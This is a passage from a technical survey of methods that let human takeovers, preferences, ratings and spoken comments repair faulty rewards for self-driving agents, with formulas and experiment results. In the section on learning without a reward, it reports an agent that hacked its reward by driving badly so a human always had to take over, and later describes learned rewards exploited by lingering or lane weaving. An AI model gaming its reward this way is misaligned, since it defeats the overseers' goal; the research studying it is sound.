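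## Supervisors who take over the controls during training

Recordings of human drivers contain few of the situations that an agent gets into through its own mistakes. A supervisor present during training sees those situations and can take over. Researchers use these takeovers in two main ways. Some keep a hand-built reward and subtract points for each takeover. Others drop the reward and train the agent only on what the supervisor did and overrode. Either way, researchers hope the takeovers will convey how people want the agent to drive without anyone having to write it down.

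### Adding takeovers to a hand-built reward

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, tested an early version with 40 participants. Each participant watched the agent train and could override it at any moment by turning a steering wheel. The agent went on learning from its reward, but training also pulled its actions towards the human's corrections. For a single correction, the strength of that pull is in essence

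$$\omega=\lambda^{k}\left(\max\left[e^{\,Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a_\pi)},\,1\right]-1\right)$$

Here Q is the agent's current estimate of the return that follows an action, a with subscript h is the human's action, and a with subscript π is the action the agent would have taken. k is the number of training drives so far, and λ is slightly below 1. If the human's action has an estimated return 1 point higher than the agent's, the pull starts at about 1.7 and fades as training continues. If the human's action has a lower estimated return, the pull is zero. Wu and colleagues report that the method improved training without requiring expert participants.

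*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, from the same group, adds a penalty for the takeover itself:

$$r'_t=r_t+r_{\text{pen}}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{a takeover begins at step }t]$$

The last factor is 1 at the first step of a takeover and 0 at every other step. In the group's experiments the penalty was −10, the same as for a collision, and completing the task earned +10. Training then works as follows:

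1. The agent drives until the supervisor takes over, and loses 10 points at that step.
2. The rest of the takeover costs nothing, because the human is now driving and the situation no longer counts as bad.
3. The program stores the human's actions together with the agent's own experience.
4. When it later draws on that store for training, it picks human actions more often, especially those that look better than what the agent would do now.
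5. It also pulls the agent's actions towards the human's, with a fixed strength.

For the fourth step, each stored human action gets a priority

$$p=|\delta|+\varepsilon+e^{\,Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a_\pi)}$$

where δ is the error in the agent's estimate of the return at that step and ε is a tiny constant. The agent's own experience gets the same priority without the last term.

The penalty also affects the driving that led up to the takeover. Each step lasts a tenth of a second and the discount factor is 0.95, so a takeover counts as a loss of about 6 points one second beforehand and 3.6 points two seconds beforehand.

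In the earlier ramp example, forcing a merge scored 9 points under the proxy reward and negotiating scored 8. Suppose each takeover subtracts 10 points and changes nothing else. If a supervisor interrupts 30% of forced merges and 5% of negotiated ones, forcing scores 6 points on average and negotiating 7.5, so the reward now favours negotiating. If a supervisor finds both alarming and interrupts 30% and 25% of them, forcing still leads by 6 to 5.5. The penalty therefore works only if the supervisor interrupts the bad manoeuvre sufficiently more often than the good one, in this case by more than 10 percentage points.

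Both methods also evaluate the human's corrections with a value that the agent learned from the hand-built reward. This makes sense if the reward is right and the supervisor is clumsy. But if the reward omits the braking of other drivers, a supervisor who turns a forced merge into a negotiated one appears to have made the outcome on the ramp 1 point worse. The earlier method would give that correction no weight. The later one would still train the agent to imitate it, but would replay it less often than a correction that scores well under the faulty reward.

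### A theorem about the takeover penalty

The 2021 paper on prioritized replay includes a proof that the takeover penalty does not change which policy is best. The proof assumes that the supervisor will always take over when the next state would be unacceptable, and that the supervisor's idea of "unacceptable" never changes. The authors concede that these assumptions are hard to maintain in practice, because attention and mood change, supervisors disagree with each other, and nobody can sort every possible camera image into acceptable and unacceptable.

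Another weakness of the proof is that it treats the takeover penalty as the safe kind of reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described. Under that scheme, a car that loses 10 points on entering a bad situation regains them on leaving it, but it never regains points lost to a takeover penalty. Even so, a penalty cannot displace the best policy if that policy never triggers it.

More importantly, a designer who wants to repair a misspecified reward should not want a guarantee that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. Under that guarantee, forcing would still be the best policy on the ramp after any number of takeovers. The theorem suits the group's purpose for the penalty, which is to speed up learning. Takeovers can correct the reward only if they change which policy is best, and the supervisor's mistakes can then change it for the worse.

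### Tests with a model in place of the supervisor

The group tested prioritized replay on two tasks in the CARLA simulator. In one, the agent controlled the speed of a car turning left from a side road into traffic at a junction without traffic lights. In the other, it steered through dense highway congestion. The corrections during training came from a model of a human driver, based on data from people driving in a simulator, and hand-written conditions determined when the model intervened. The group used this setup to make the comparison between algorithms fair and repeatable.

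In the left turn, the agent matched the best average reward of the rival methods in fewer than 50 drives. Over 50 test runs, it covered an average of 21.28 metres, about the full length of the turn, before finishing or crashing. The model that had supervised it averaged slightly less, at 20.70 metres.

The researchers also tested poor guidance by replacing a third of the human model's corrections with random actions. Their agent drove about as well as before, while another agent that imitated all corrections equally drove 2.1% less far on average. This supports weighting corrections by their quality. But the corrections came at the same moments as before, so the test does not cover an inattentive supervisor who misses a bad merge altogether.

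### Learning without a reward

Because the agent's reward may itself be wrong, other researchers remove it. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) explain why researchers cannot simply replace it with +1 for each of the human's actions during a takeover and −1 for each action the human overrode. Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action partly by the situation that follows it. The overridden action was never carried out, so nobody knows what would have followed, and the program can apply only the +1. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned nothing useful because of reward hacking: it could earn the most reward by driving badly all the time, so that the human always had to take over.

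Their solution is to attach the labels directly to the agent's value estimates instead of to the rewards. For every step of a takeover, training minimises

$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2$$

where a with subscript n is the action the agent proposed. This pushes the value of the human's action towards 1 and that of the overridden action towards −1, and it does not need to know what the overridden action would have led to. A second term spreads these values to steps without a label:

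$$\Big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big)^2$$

The formula makes the value of each action approach the discounted value of the best action available in the next situation, and it includes no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, an action that leads to a correction valued at 1 gets a value of about 0.90 if taken one second before the correction and 0.61 if taken five seconds before. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value.

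The formula spreads the good label to earlier actions much better than the bad one, because it uses only the value of the best next action. Suppose the agent approaches a queue too fast and the supervisor brakes at the last moment. Braking gets a value of 1, and the fast approach gets nearly as much because it led to a situation where a good action was available. Training therefore teaches the agent to recover from dangerous situations but gives it little reason to avoid them. A penalty for the takeover would have marked the approach itself as bad. Takeovers still became rarer as training went on, so this flaw evidently did not prevent the agent from improving.

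The idea has a forerunner in human-AI copilot optimization (HACO), which Li, Peng and Zhou published in 2022. Expanding the squares in the labelling formula shows how the two are related:

$$2\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big)+Q(s,a_n)^2+Q(s,a_h)^2+2$$

The first term alone keeps pushing the two values apart, and HACO has nothing to limit the gap. The squared terms in the newer method keep the values bounded. HACO also stores human and agent experience together and samples from it uniformly, so rare corrections are outnumbered by thousands of ordinary steps. Peng and colleagues draw half of each training batch from the human's steps. They also removed the random variation from the agent's actions, because participants found the car's constant twitching tiring to watch.

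### Experiments with real supervisors

For the new method, Peng and colleagues recruited five students aged 20 to 30 with driving licences and experience of video games. The main tests used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads automatically, and included heavy traffic, obstacles and parked vehicles. The table gives the results when participants used a keyboard. TD3 and SAC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, trained on the simulator's own reward.

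| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by the human | Crashes in training | Test drives that arrived | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | None | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | None | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |
| HACO | 40,000 | 48% | 130 | 14% | 1.65 |
| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 37% | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| Human driving alone | 30,000 | 100% | 39 | 97% | 0.39 |

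The agent needed a twenty-fifth of the training steps and crashed far less while learning, since a person was there to prevent it. Training with a gamepad took about an hour. In CARLA, the agent learned to drive in half an hour and reached its destination in 73% of test drives, compared with 40% for HACO. In the game Grand Theft Auto V, training took 16 minutes.

The finished agent crashed nearly twice as often per drive as the one trained with TD3. The success rate doesn't reflect this, because a test drive counts as a success if the car arrives, even if it hit something on the way. The simulator's reward also penalises crashes lightly. It gives 1 point for each metre and deducts 5 or 6 for a collision, so six metres of driving are enough to offset one. The published figures come from the best version of each agent across repeated evaluations, which makes all the agents look better than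 they typically were.

These experiments are a weak test of whether takeovers convey an unwritten goal, because Peng and colleagues told the participants what the task was and how the benchmark would calculate success and route completion. A participant who took over whenever the car seemed likely to miss its destination was teaching the agent the benchmark's measure. The results show that people can teach an agent such a measure quickly.

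Adding the simulator's reward to the method lowered the arrival rate from 86% to 76%, and Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. But adding the reward also lowered crashes from 0.90 to 0.77 per drive, so anyone who cares more about crashes than arrivals might prefer that version.

### Applying each correction to a predicted future

A supervisor often has to correct the same mistake several times, because the agent learns about the situation where the takeover happened and not about the more dangerous ones that would have followed. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to fill in the missing situations. Their method works in cycles of ten steps, or one second:

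1. The agent proposes an action, and a program predicts where the car would go if it repeated that action for a second.
2. The supervisor sees the predicted path as a row of dots on the screen and decides whether to take over.
3. If the supervisor takes over, the program records the human's action and the agent's proposal.
4. The program then assumes that the supervisor would make the same choice between these two actions in each of the next few predicted situations, and stores each one as a preference.

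For every predicted situation s̃, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s)\Big)$$

The function σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and β is a small constant. This first term makes the human's action more likely than the agent's in situations the car never reached. A second term makes the agent imitate the human in situations where the human drove.

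Applying the correction too far ahead can teach the agent the wrong action, since a sharp turn of the wheel that avoids a parked car now may be wrong half a second later. But if the correction is applied to too few predicted situations, the agent learns nothing about the danger. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the agent can be than the supervisor, with one term for each of these errors. In MetaDrive, applying the correction four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best.

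Five students again served as supervisors. The table shows the results after 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes with the new method. Expert intervention learning, an older method, treats the moments just before a takeover as bad driving too.

| Method | Steps driven by the human | Test drives that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning | 29% | 76% |
| Proxy value propagation | 49% | 46% |
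| HACO | 63% | 11% |
| Expert intervention learning | 69% | 1% |
| Human driving alone | 100% | 95% |

This is a clear improvement in how much the agent gets out of each takeover. The ranking comes from the laboratory that developed three of the four methods, and an independent comparison would be worth having. (Proxy value propagation does better in its own paper, with four times as many steps.)

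In further tests by Cai and colleagues, a neural network acted as the supervisor and took over whenever the agent was predicted to crash, leave the road or drive too slowly. The agent reached its destination in 80% of test drives, compared with 83% for the supervisor. The supervisor had itself learned from a formula over 20 million steps, and it never failed to respond to a predicted crash.

The main version of the method predicts the future by running the simulator forward, which is impossible on a real road. A simpler version calculates only the car's own path and assumes that everyone else stands still. In MetaDrive, this reduced arrivals only slightly, from 81% to 78%. The effect could be much larger in a merge. If the agent drives at 15 metres per second and a car 10 metres behind in the next lane is doing 25, the two will be side by side after one second. The prediction would place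 the other car 25 metres back, so the path would look clear to the supervisor.

### Falling back on a traffic model

All these methods work less well if the supervisor drives badly. Huang, Sheng and Chen's earlier reward-free method, HAIM-DRL, relied on a human mentor and tried to limit that person's workload. To handle bad driving by the human, their "physics-enhanced" method in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also calculates what a conventional traffic model would do. When the human takes over, the program estimates the value of the human's action and of the model's action, and carries out the action with the higher estimate.

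Huang and colleagues say that the resulting policy will do at least as well as the traffic model even if the human's guidance deteriorates. They report that it was safer and more efficient than other methods when the quality of the guidance varied.

A floor of this kind can fail if the estimated values are wrong, because the program can then choose a bad human action over a good one from the model, or the reverse. Huang and colleagues average several value networks to make the estimates more reliable. But those networks learn what people prefer from the same supervisors whose mistakes they are supposed to catch, so they could overvalue a habit that all the supervisors share.

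The performance floor is also only as high as the traffic model's own performance. The Intelligent Driver Model, for example, sets a useful minimum for following other cars on a highway. But at the end of a ramp in dense traffic, an agent might do at least as well as that model just by waiting safely.

### What the absence of a takeover means

A supervisor who does nothing may approve of the driving, may not be looking, or may think a fault isn't worth correcting. Peng and colleagues interpret the absence of a takeover as a sign that the driving matches human preferences. The agent's uninterrupted steps get no label, but values spread through them from the labelled steps.

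Suppose an agent forces its way into a lane 100 times. Ten of these merges are dangerous and 90 are merely rude. The supervisor interrupts nine of the dangerous ones and nine of the rude ones. The other 82 merges enter the agent's experience as acceptable driving, even though 81 of them are rude merges that made somebody brake hard. Under a method that keeps the hand-built reward, those 81 merges earn their usual points, so the fault in the reward remains wherever the supervisor doesn't intervene.

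Peng and colleagues state a bound that shows how missed takeovers add up. Let κ be the chance that a step contains an undesired action and the supervisor lets it pass, ε the chance that the human's own action is undesired, and ψ the share of steps on which the human drives. The discounted number of undesired actions over a training drive is then at most

$$\frac{\kappa+\varepsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

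Peng and colleagues did not measure how often supervisors miss a needed takeover or how often they make errors while driving. With invented rates of 1% for missed takeovers and 2% for driving errors, a takeover share of 37% and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 1.74, and missed takeovers account for more than half of it. The bound applies only while the supervisor is present, not when the agent later drives alone. Peng and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that supervisors are always attentive and always demonstrate the right action.

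How often people take over also depends on factors unrelated to how they want the agent to drive, such as the control device. With the same method in the same simulator, participants drove 19% of the steps with a gamepad, 26% with a steering wheel and 37% with a keyboard. Part of this difference may come from what the agent learned from each device. For instance, participants tended to push the gamepad's stick to its limits, and HACO, which does not bound its values, learned so badly from these extreme movements that it never reached a destination in testing.

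The proposed remedies are partial. Peng and colleagues suggest that the program could request help when its uncertainty is high, which would let the supervisor rest between requests. But an agent trained to force merges may do so with high confidence, and then it would not request help. For bad demonstrations, they propose adding a simple cost to the training environment, but this still requires someone to specify part of the reward by hand.

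### Late takeovers and outcomes that nobody sees

People need time to notice a problem and react. If that takes 0.7 seconds in a simulator with ten steps a second, the agent has carried out about seven faulty actions before the takeover, and proxy value propagation stores all seven as uninterrupted driving. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model this delay. The takeover penalty handles the delay better because discounting passes the loss back to the preceding seconds, including any harmless steps. Predictive preference learning addresses the delay itself by showing the supervisor the agent's plan before the car carries it out.

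Faster takeovers also make it harder to tell whether the agent's action would have worked. Suppose the agent on the ramp edges towards the next lane to ask for a gap, and the supervisor steers back for fear that the driver alongside won't give way. That driver might have been about to slow down, but the takeover prevents anyone from finding out. Proxy value propagation labels the edging −1 and the retreat +1, just as it would if a crash had been certain. Even if seven in ten drivers would have yielded, a nervous supervisor will teach the agent that negotiating is always wrong and leave it waiting at the end of the ramp.

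A relaxed supervisor can make the opposite mistake, letting the agent cut in because the driver behind always brakes in time. The agent then learns that cutting in is fine. In both cases, the decision whether to take over mixes what the supervisor expects another driver to do with what the supervisor thinks that driver should have to tolerate. Rewards inferred from recorded merges had the same ambiguity.

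A simulator could in principle settle the factual half of the question by saving the situation at the moment of the takeover and continuing it without the supervisor. The simulator version of predictive preference learning does something similar, but only for one second, which is often too short for another driver to notice the car and make room. A longer run would need simulated drivers who yield as real ones do. In the left-turn test in CARLA, for example, the researchers set every other car not to yield to the agent. A supervisor who expects no one to yield is therefore always right in that test, and the agent can learn to find gaps but not to prompt other drivers to make room.

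### Ordinary drivers on a familiar route

Drivers often take over from assistance systems, without meaning to teach the car anything. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the car maker Porsche, tried to learn from these takeovers. Their system controls only the car's speed, using a map to slow down for curves and reduced speed limits, and it copies the behaviour of a function already on the market.

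Schwager and colleagues decided against the kind of learning described above because it works well only when an expert takes over consistently. Earlier research on commuters had found that ordinary drivers are inconsistent, intervening repeatedly in a few curves but not in others that looked much the same. A method that learns one general rule from such behavior would have to treat either the interventions or their absence as noise. The researchers therefore adjust the speed only where the driver intervened.

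They did not want to copy the driver exactly either. People react late and then overreact, and studies disagree on whether drivers want an automated car to drive as they do or more cautiously. After each drive, the program makes these changes for every press of a pedal:

1. It moves the start of the driver's correction back along the road by half the correction's length, up to a distance that the car covers in three seconds, to make up for the delay. A correction between 100 and 140 metres along the route would now start at 80.
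2. It adjusts the speeds so that the stretched correction joins the rest of the drive without a jump.
3. It takes the average of this corrected speed and the system's own speed, to tone down the overreaction.
4. It smooths the result, which becomes the system's speed at that place on the next drive.

If the system takes a curve at 50 km/h and the driver speeds up to 60, the next drive will use about 55. A driver who still wants 60 can press the pedal again and get 57.5. Repeated corrections address the ambiguity of a single takeover because the driver experiences the result of each one and can accept it or correct it further. A supervisor who ends a merge does not get to see how the system handles the same situation after the correction.

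The researchers tested the system in a driving simulator with 43 regular users of driver assistance, recruited from several departments of one organisation. Participants drove the same route several times, and the researchers compared the learning system with the ordinary one. With the learning system, participants were significantly more satisfied and intervened significantly less often. Their higher satisfaction makes it unlikely that they intervened less because they had given up correcting the car.

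This is the best evidence so far that a car can learn what its driver wants from ordinary takeovers, even when they are late, exaggerated and irregular. It concerns one person's preferences on an open road. The method relies on the place staying the same from one drive to the next, as a curve does, so it doesn't suit merges, where the gap and the other drivers are different every time.

A driver's preferences may also be bad for other people. The ordinary system never exceeds the speed limit unless the driver tells it to, but when a driver raises the set speed by 5 km/h, the program adopts the change in full, without averaging. A driver who habitually goes a little over the limit will therefore end up with a car that does so unprompted, and will probably be pleased with it. The takeovers have improved the reward by the driver's standard, but perhaps not by the standard of the people who live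 along the road.

### Evidence from traffic that responds

Little of this testing shows what takeovers teach an agent about its effect on other drivers. The other cars in the CARLA tests of prioritized replay followed the Intelligent Driver Model, so none of them opened a gap for the agent. Peng and colleagues and Cai and colleagues trained their agents in heavy traffic, but they counted arrivals, distance and crashes, so a merge that made another car brake hard would have counted as a success. Schwager and colleagues concentrated on free driving, where no other car determines the agent's speed.

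None of these experiments put human drivers in the cars around the supervisor's. Researchers could put several human drivers into one simulator, as DiPirro and colleagues did with pairs of drivers, and ask those who had to make room for the agent what they thought of it. Comparing their answers with the supervisor's takeovers would directly test how well the supervisor represents the other drivers.

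Companies that test automated cars on public roads could be a large source of such takeovers. According to Huang and colleagues, Zoox drove 710,409 miles with a safety driver in California in 2023, and Cruise drove 583,624. These figures do not show how often the safety drivers took over or whether either company used the takeovers for training. The Porsche researchers have published their method and results, but their evidence comes from regular users of driver assistance in a simulator. The findings may not apply to professional safety drivers, who have different instructions and reasons to intervene.

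## Repairing a faulty reward from preferences and comments

If people judge the driving afterwards instead of taking over, the agent can finish a merge and people can consider the outcome. Several methods use these judgements to repair a reward that a designer has already written. The simplest judgement is a choice between two drives, while marks, ratings and spoken comments carry more information.

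### A learned correction on top of the proxy

In preference-based reward repair, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first posted in October 2025, the designer's reward stays in place and a neural network g adds a correction at every step:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s')=\hat r(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

The reasoning is that designers often get most of a reward right, so correcting a few errors should take fewer judgements than learning a whole reward from scratch. The method also needs a *reference policy*, some existing way of driving that need not be good. It then repeats a cycle:

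1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record drives from that policy and from the reference policy.
3. Pair each trained drive with each reference drive and ask which is better.
4. Fit the correction again to all the preferences collected so far.

Suppose the trained policy forces its way off the ramp, the reference policy negotiates, and a person prefers the negotiated merge. In the earlier example, the proxy gives forcing 9 points and negotiating 8. A correction could fix the order by raising the negotiated merge's score or lowering the forced one's, and the preference alone does not determine which.

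The training loss settles this in favour of lowering. It sorts the pairs into those where the original proxy agrees with the person, D⁺, and those where it disagrees, D⁻. With g(τ) for the total correction over a drive and τ* for the drive the person preferred, training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}g(\tau^*)^2$$

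| Part of the loss | Effect |
|---|---|
| Preference loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ | Makes people's actual choices more probable under the corrected reward, using the Bradley-Terry model |
| Sum over D⁺ | Discourages any correction to drives that the proxy already ranked correctly |
| Sum over D⁻ | Discourages changing the preferred drive, so the correction falls mainly on the rejected one |

On the ramp, taking more than 1 point off the forced merge restores the order, and the negotiated merge keeps its 8 points.

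Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this design because in most known cases of reward hacking, the reward for something is too high. Raising the reward for the preferred drives also has a drawback, since it teaches the agent to copy the reference policy. In one of their tests, the agent had to water tomatoes in a small gridworld, and the reference policy watered only three of them. Without the two extra sums, the agent overvalued those three and did not look for the rest.

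The weights λ₁ and λ₂ both equal 10 divided by the number of pairs in D⁺. Their influence therefore shrinks as D⁺ grows, and the correction can still raise a reward when that is needed to fit the preferences.

### The result on the blocked ramp

One of the four test tasks was the highway merge in which training on mean speed had led automated cars to block the ramp. The reference policy imitated a handful of drives by the Intelligent Driver Model. Each round compared each of 19 trained drives with each of 19 reference drives, producing 361 preferences.

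A program, rather than people, generated all of these preferences by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model, using the true reward based on everyone's journey time. The program had information on how every vehicle had fared, and its only errors were random ones that fit the method's own model.

After two updates, or 722 preferences, the repaired reward did as well in traffic as a reward learned from scratch. In the other three tasks, it did much better than every rival at that point. To test whether such differences could be due to chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the preference-learning methods with nine random seeds, dropped the two best and two worst results, and averaged the middle five. Traffic was the only task where the repaired reward never beat every rival by a statistically significant margin. No rival significantly beat it in any task once it had received preferences, and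 from the second round its average in traffic was at least as high as theirs.

The traffic result is therefore good evidence that this repair works with an ideal judge, but not that it needs fewer judgements than starting from scratch. Other repair methods became about as efficient in traffic when they used the same loss, so the comparisons with the reference policy may have added little there. This repair was steadier, however. The other methods sometimes got worse as they received more preferences, and a designer without the true reward could not tell which rounds were good.

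### What the guarantee assumes

The researchers also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof uses *regret*, which measures how much worse each decision was than the best one available:

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

V* is the return a perfect driver could expect from the situation, and Q* is what that driver could expect after taking the recorded action first. The main assumptions are:

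- People always prefer the drive with less regret and never make a mistake.
- The method fits its correction with this same model of judgement, and the corrected reward agrees with every preference.
- People compare every drive that the trained policy could produce with every drive that the reference policy could produce, and both sets are finite.
- The trained policy is the best possible one for the corrected reward, and the two extra sums in the loss fade to nothing.

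The best policy for the corrected reward has no regret under that reward, so none of its drives has more regret than a reference drive. The corrected reward ranks every pair of drives as people do, so people must also find each of the policy's drives at least as good as the reference drive.

The traffic experiment did not meet all these conditions. The simulated judge made random errors and compared total rewards instead of regret, and 19 drives cannot cover everything a policy might do in traffic. The theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work, but it does not certify the tested policies.

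Even if every assumption holds, the reference policy limits how strong the guarantee is. In the ramp example, the true reward is 0 points for waiting, 4 for forcing and 8 for negotiating.

| Reference policy | Drive that people prefer | Does the proxy agree? | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiates | Negotiated merge | No | Forcing loses points until the agent stops doing it |
| Waits | Forced merge | Yes | Forcing keeps its points and the agent continues |

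When the reference policy is to wait, the agent satisfies the guarantee by merging rudely, because a rude merge is better than no merge. People never see a negotiated merge, so they can't express a preference for it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, where the repair stops at a policy that is better than the reference but not optimal.

Judges' random errors can help here. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 2 judges in 100 would prefer waiting to the forced merge, while the proxy predicts only about 1 in 8,000. The excess shows that forcing has an advantage over waiting of less than 9 points. This may partly explain why even a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well in the experiments. But the inference is valid only if people make mistakes at the rate the model assumes.

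A version of the method with a stronger theoretical guarantee also compares other policies that could still be the best. The researchers did not use it in the main experiments because finding those policies is impractical when the reward is a neural network.

### Marking a bad stretch and explaining it

A preference between two drives of 300 steps does not show which steps were at fault. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) had already tried a more direct approach in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*. Their method, ITERS, pauses training at intervals and shows the user the agent's ten best drives according to the current reward. The user marks where a bad stretch begins and ends, and explains the mark by pointing to a feature of the situation or to the actions, or by writing a simple rule.

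The explanation lets the program apply one mark more widely. It makes 10,000 variations of the marked stretch, keeping what the user named and randomising the rest. A neural network then learns to predict m, the number of times the user has marked a stretch of this kind. Written as a penalty, the new reward is

$$r'_t=r_t-\lambda\,m(\text{last few steps})$$

If the behaviour continues, the user marks it again and the penalty grows, so the user does not need to know the right penalty in advance.

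In the driving test, the agent drove on a four-lane highway with a reward for avoiding collisions and keeping a safe speed, but the reward was missing a penalty for changing lanes. A simulated user marked every five-step stretch that contained more than two lane changes, and gave the car's sideways position as the reason. The user made an average of 123.33 marks over 50 rounds. With λ = 2, the agent eventually changed lanes about as rarely as one trained with the missing penalty. With λ = 0.5 or 1, it did not reach that rate within 50 rounds.

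Gajcin and colleagues report lane changes because the overall scores under the different rewards were too close to show a clear difference. The test therefore shows that feedback can remove a particular habit, but it gives little evidence about the driving as a whole. They did not compare ITERS with other methods because they knew of none that let feedback contradict the reward, and they left a study with real users for later.

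ITERS also corrects driving beyond the exact stretches people see, and the user's explanation determines how far the correction extends. Someone who marks a forced merge and names the car's sideways position would also penalise considerate merges. Naming the speed of the car behind would describe the fault more closely, and the agent in this test did observe the speeds of its four nearest neighbours. However, the random variations would still include drivers who slowed down for other reasons. A fault that never appears in the ten best drives is not corrected unless it resembles something the user has marked.

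### Ratings from the person crossing the road

In a 2024 experiment at the University of Warwick, 124 students each controlled a pedestrian in a simple computer simulation and met a self-driving car 50 times, in five blocks of ten encounters. After each encounter, they rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering from −3 to +3.

The reward had separate terms favouring higher speed, closeness to the destination and smooth steering. A participant's rating changed the shape of the corresponding term. A low rating dampened the highest rewards for that term, which the researchers hoped would lead the agent away from its usual behaviour. They had already trained cars for all 125 combinations of settings, so the next car could appear to respond at once. The car returned to the original reward at the start of each block.

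Over the first ten encounters, the median rating rose from −1.33 to −0.66, an improvement that would arise by chance about one time in 200. Higher ratings of position and steering accounted for the improvement, while ratings of speed stayed near zero. Ratings also rose significantly within the second block, but not within the last three.

The researchers suggest that the cars may have reached the best performance these 125 settings allowed, or that participants may have adjusted their expectations. Cars that a researcher secretly drove still had a much higher median rating (1.67) than the automated ones (−0.67). A car trained on a plain fixed reward had a median of −0.33. Part of the gap between the human-driven and automated cars came from stopping training early, since many of the automated cars wandered near their destination.

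The choice of reward terms also limited what the ratings could correct. The only term concerning the pedestrian was an extreme penalty for a collision, so no rating could directly make the car leave more room. A low rating for speed also did not show whether the car was too fast or too slow. The experiment shows that people outside the car can influence its reward, but only to address faults for which the designer has already provided an adjustment.

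### Combining a correction with words

The more recent *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a physical correction, such as a turn of the steering wheel, with a spoken comment. The reward is a weighted sum of up to six features: distances to cones, puddles and other cars, position in the lane, risk of leaving the road, and speed.

A correction alone is ambiguous because it usually changes several features at once. Someone who steers away from a traffic cone may also leave the centre of the lane, and a program that sees only the steering may conclude that the driver dislikes the centre. QuickLAP uses a language model to decide which features the comment concerns and how far their weights should move. For each feature i, the weight θ changes by

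$$\Delta\theta_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i+\mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}$$

ΔΦ is how much the correction changed the feature, and μ is the weight change that the language model suggests. σ² is large when the suggestion is uncertain, and Λ is large when the comment does not concern the feature.

In the following example with invented values, the correction increases the distance-from-cone feature by 1 and lowers the lane-keeping feature by 1.

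| Feedback | Change in weight, distance from cone | Change in weight, lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Steering and "Be careful" | +0.90 | −0.80 |
| Steering and "Stay away from the cones" | +1.80 | −0.01 |

The vague comment changes little, so the steering still dominates. The specific one strengthens the intended change and almost eliminates the accidental one.

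Abi Nader and colleagues first tested this with simulated people whose true weights they knew. In a scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with corrections alone, 0.30 when the comment only selected the relevant features, and 0.08 with the full method. They then recruited 15 non-experts to teach a simulated car using a steering wheel and their own words. The full method had a significantly lower error than both a version that learned from corrections alone and one that left the correction out of the final update. Participants also preferred it to corrections alone and found it more understandable, though not significantly easier to use.

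These results are better evidence than simulated judgements because they come from real people. But the researchers first showed participants the driving they were supposed to teach. The study therefore measured how well people could communicate a known goal, not whether they could recognise a fault for themselves.

The new weights apply everywhere, so a correction at one cone affects how the car passes every later cone. But the repair can only change the weights on the six listed features, and none of them measures another driver's braking. If a passenger complained about a forced merge, the language model would probably raise the weight on distance to other cars, and the car might start avoiding traffic in general.

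Recording and processing a comment took about 3 to 6 seconds. A merge may be over by then, in which case the comment can only improve the next one.

### Rewards that learn the wrong feature

The lane-keeping error is one example of a learned reward that favours something that merely accompanied good driving. More judgements do not always help. In the tomato gridworld, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained an agent on a reward learned from scratch from 1,800 preferences, in which the drive that visited more tomatoes was always preferred. The true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato, but the learned reward counted every entry into a tomato's square, so the agent went to one tomato and stayed there.

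A similar mistake could arise on the road when people prefer drives in which the car reaches the target lane. If the learned reward function gives reward for each move into that lane, the agent can get more reward by weaving in and out of it.

Preference-based repair avoided this error in the gridworld, apparently because the proxy reward already contained most of the true reward. It did not recover near-optimal behaviour when it started from a randomly initialised reward. Its protection against misleading correlations therefore comes partly from the parts of the reward that the designer specified correctly.

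A good starting proxy is not enough if the comparisons cover too little of the environment. Residual reward modelling, a similar repair method that Chenyang Cao and colleagues published in 2025, only compares drives from the agent being repaired. In the gridworld, that agent headed for a sprinkler that the proxy overvalued, passing three tomatoes on the way. Judges preferred the drives that visited more of those tomatoes, so the repair raised the reward in that area. The agent never explored the upper half of the grid, so the repair did not correct the reward there. The method had worked well on robotics tasks, where the proxy probably led the agent closer to the goal.

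### A wrong model of how people choose

The usual model assumes that people choose between stretches of driving by adding up the rewards in each. In 2022, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and others found that regret predicted people's choices between short stretches better than this sum did.

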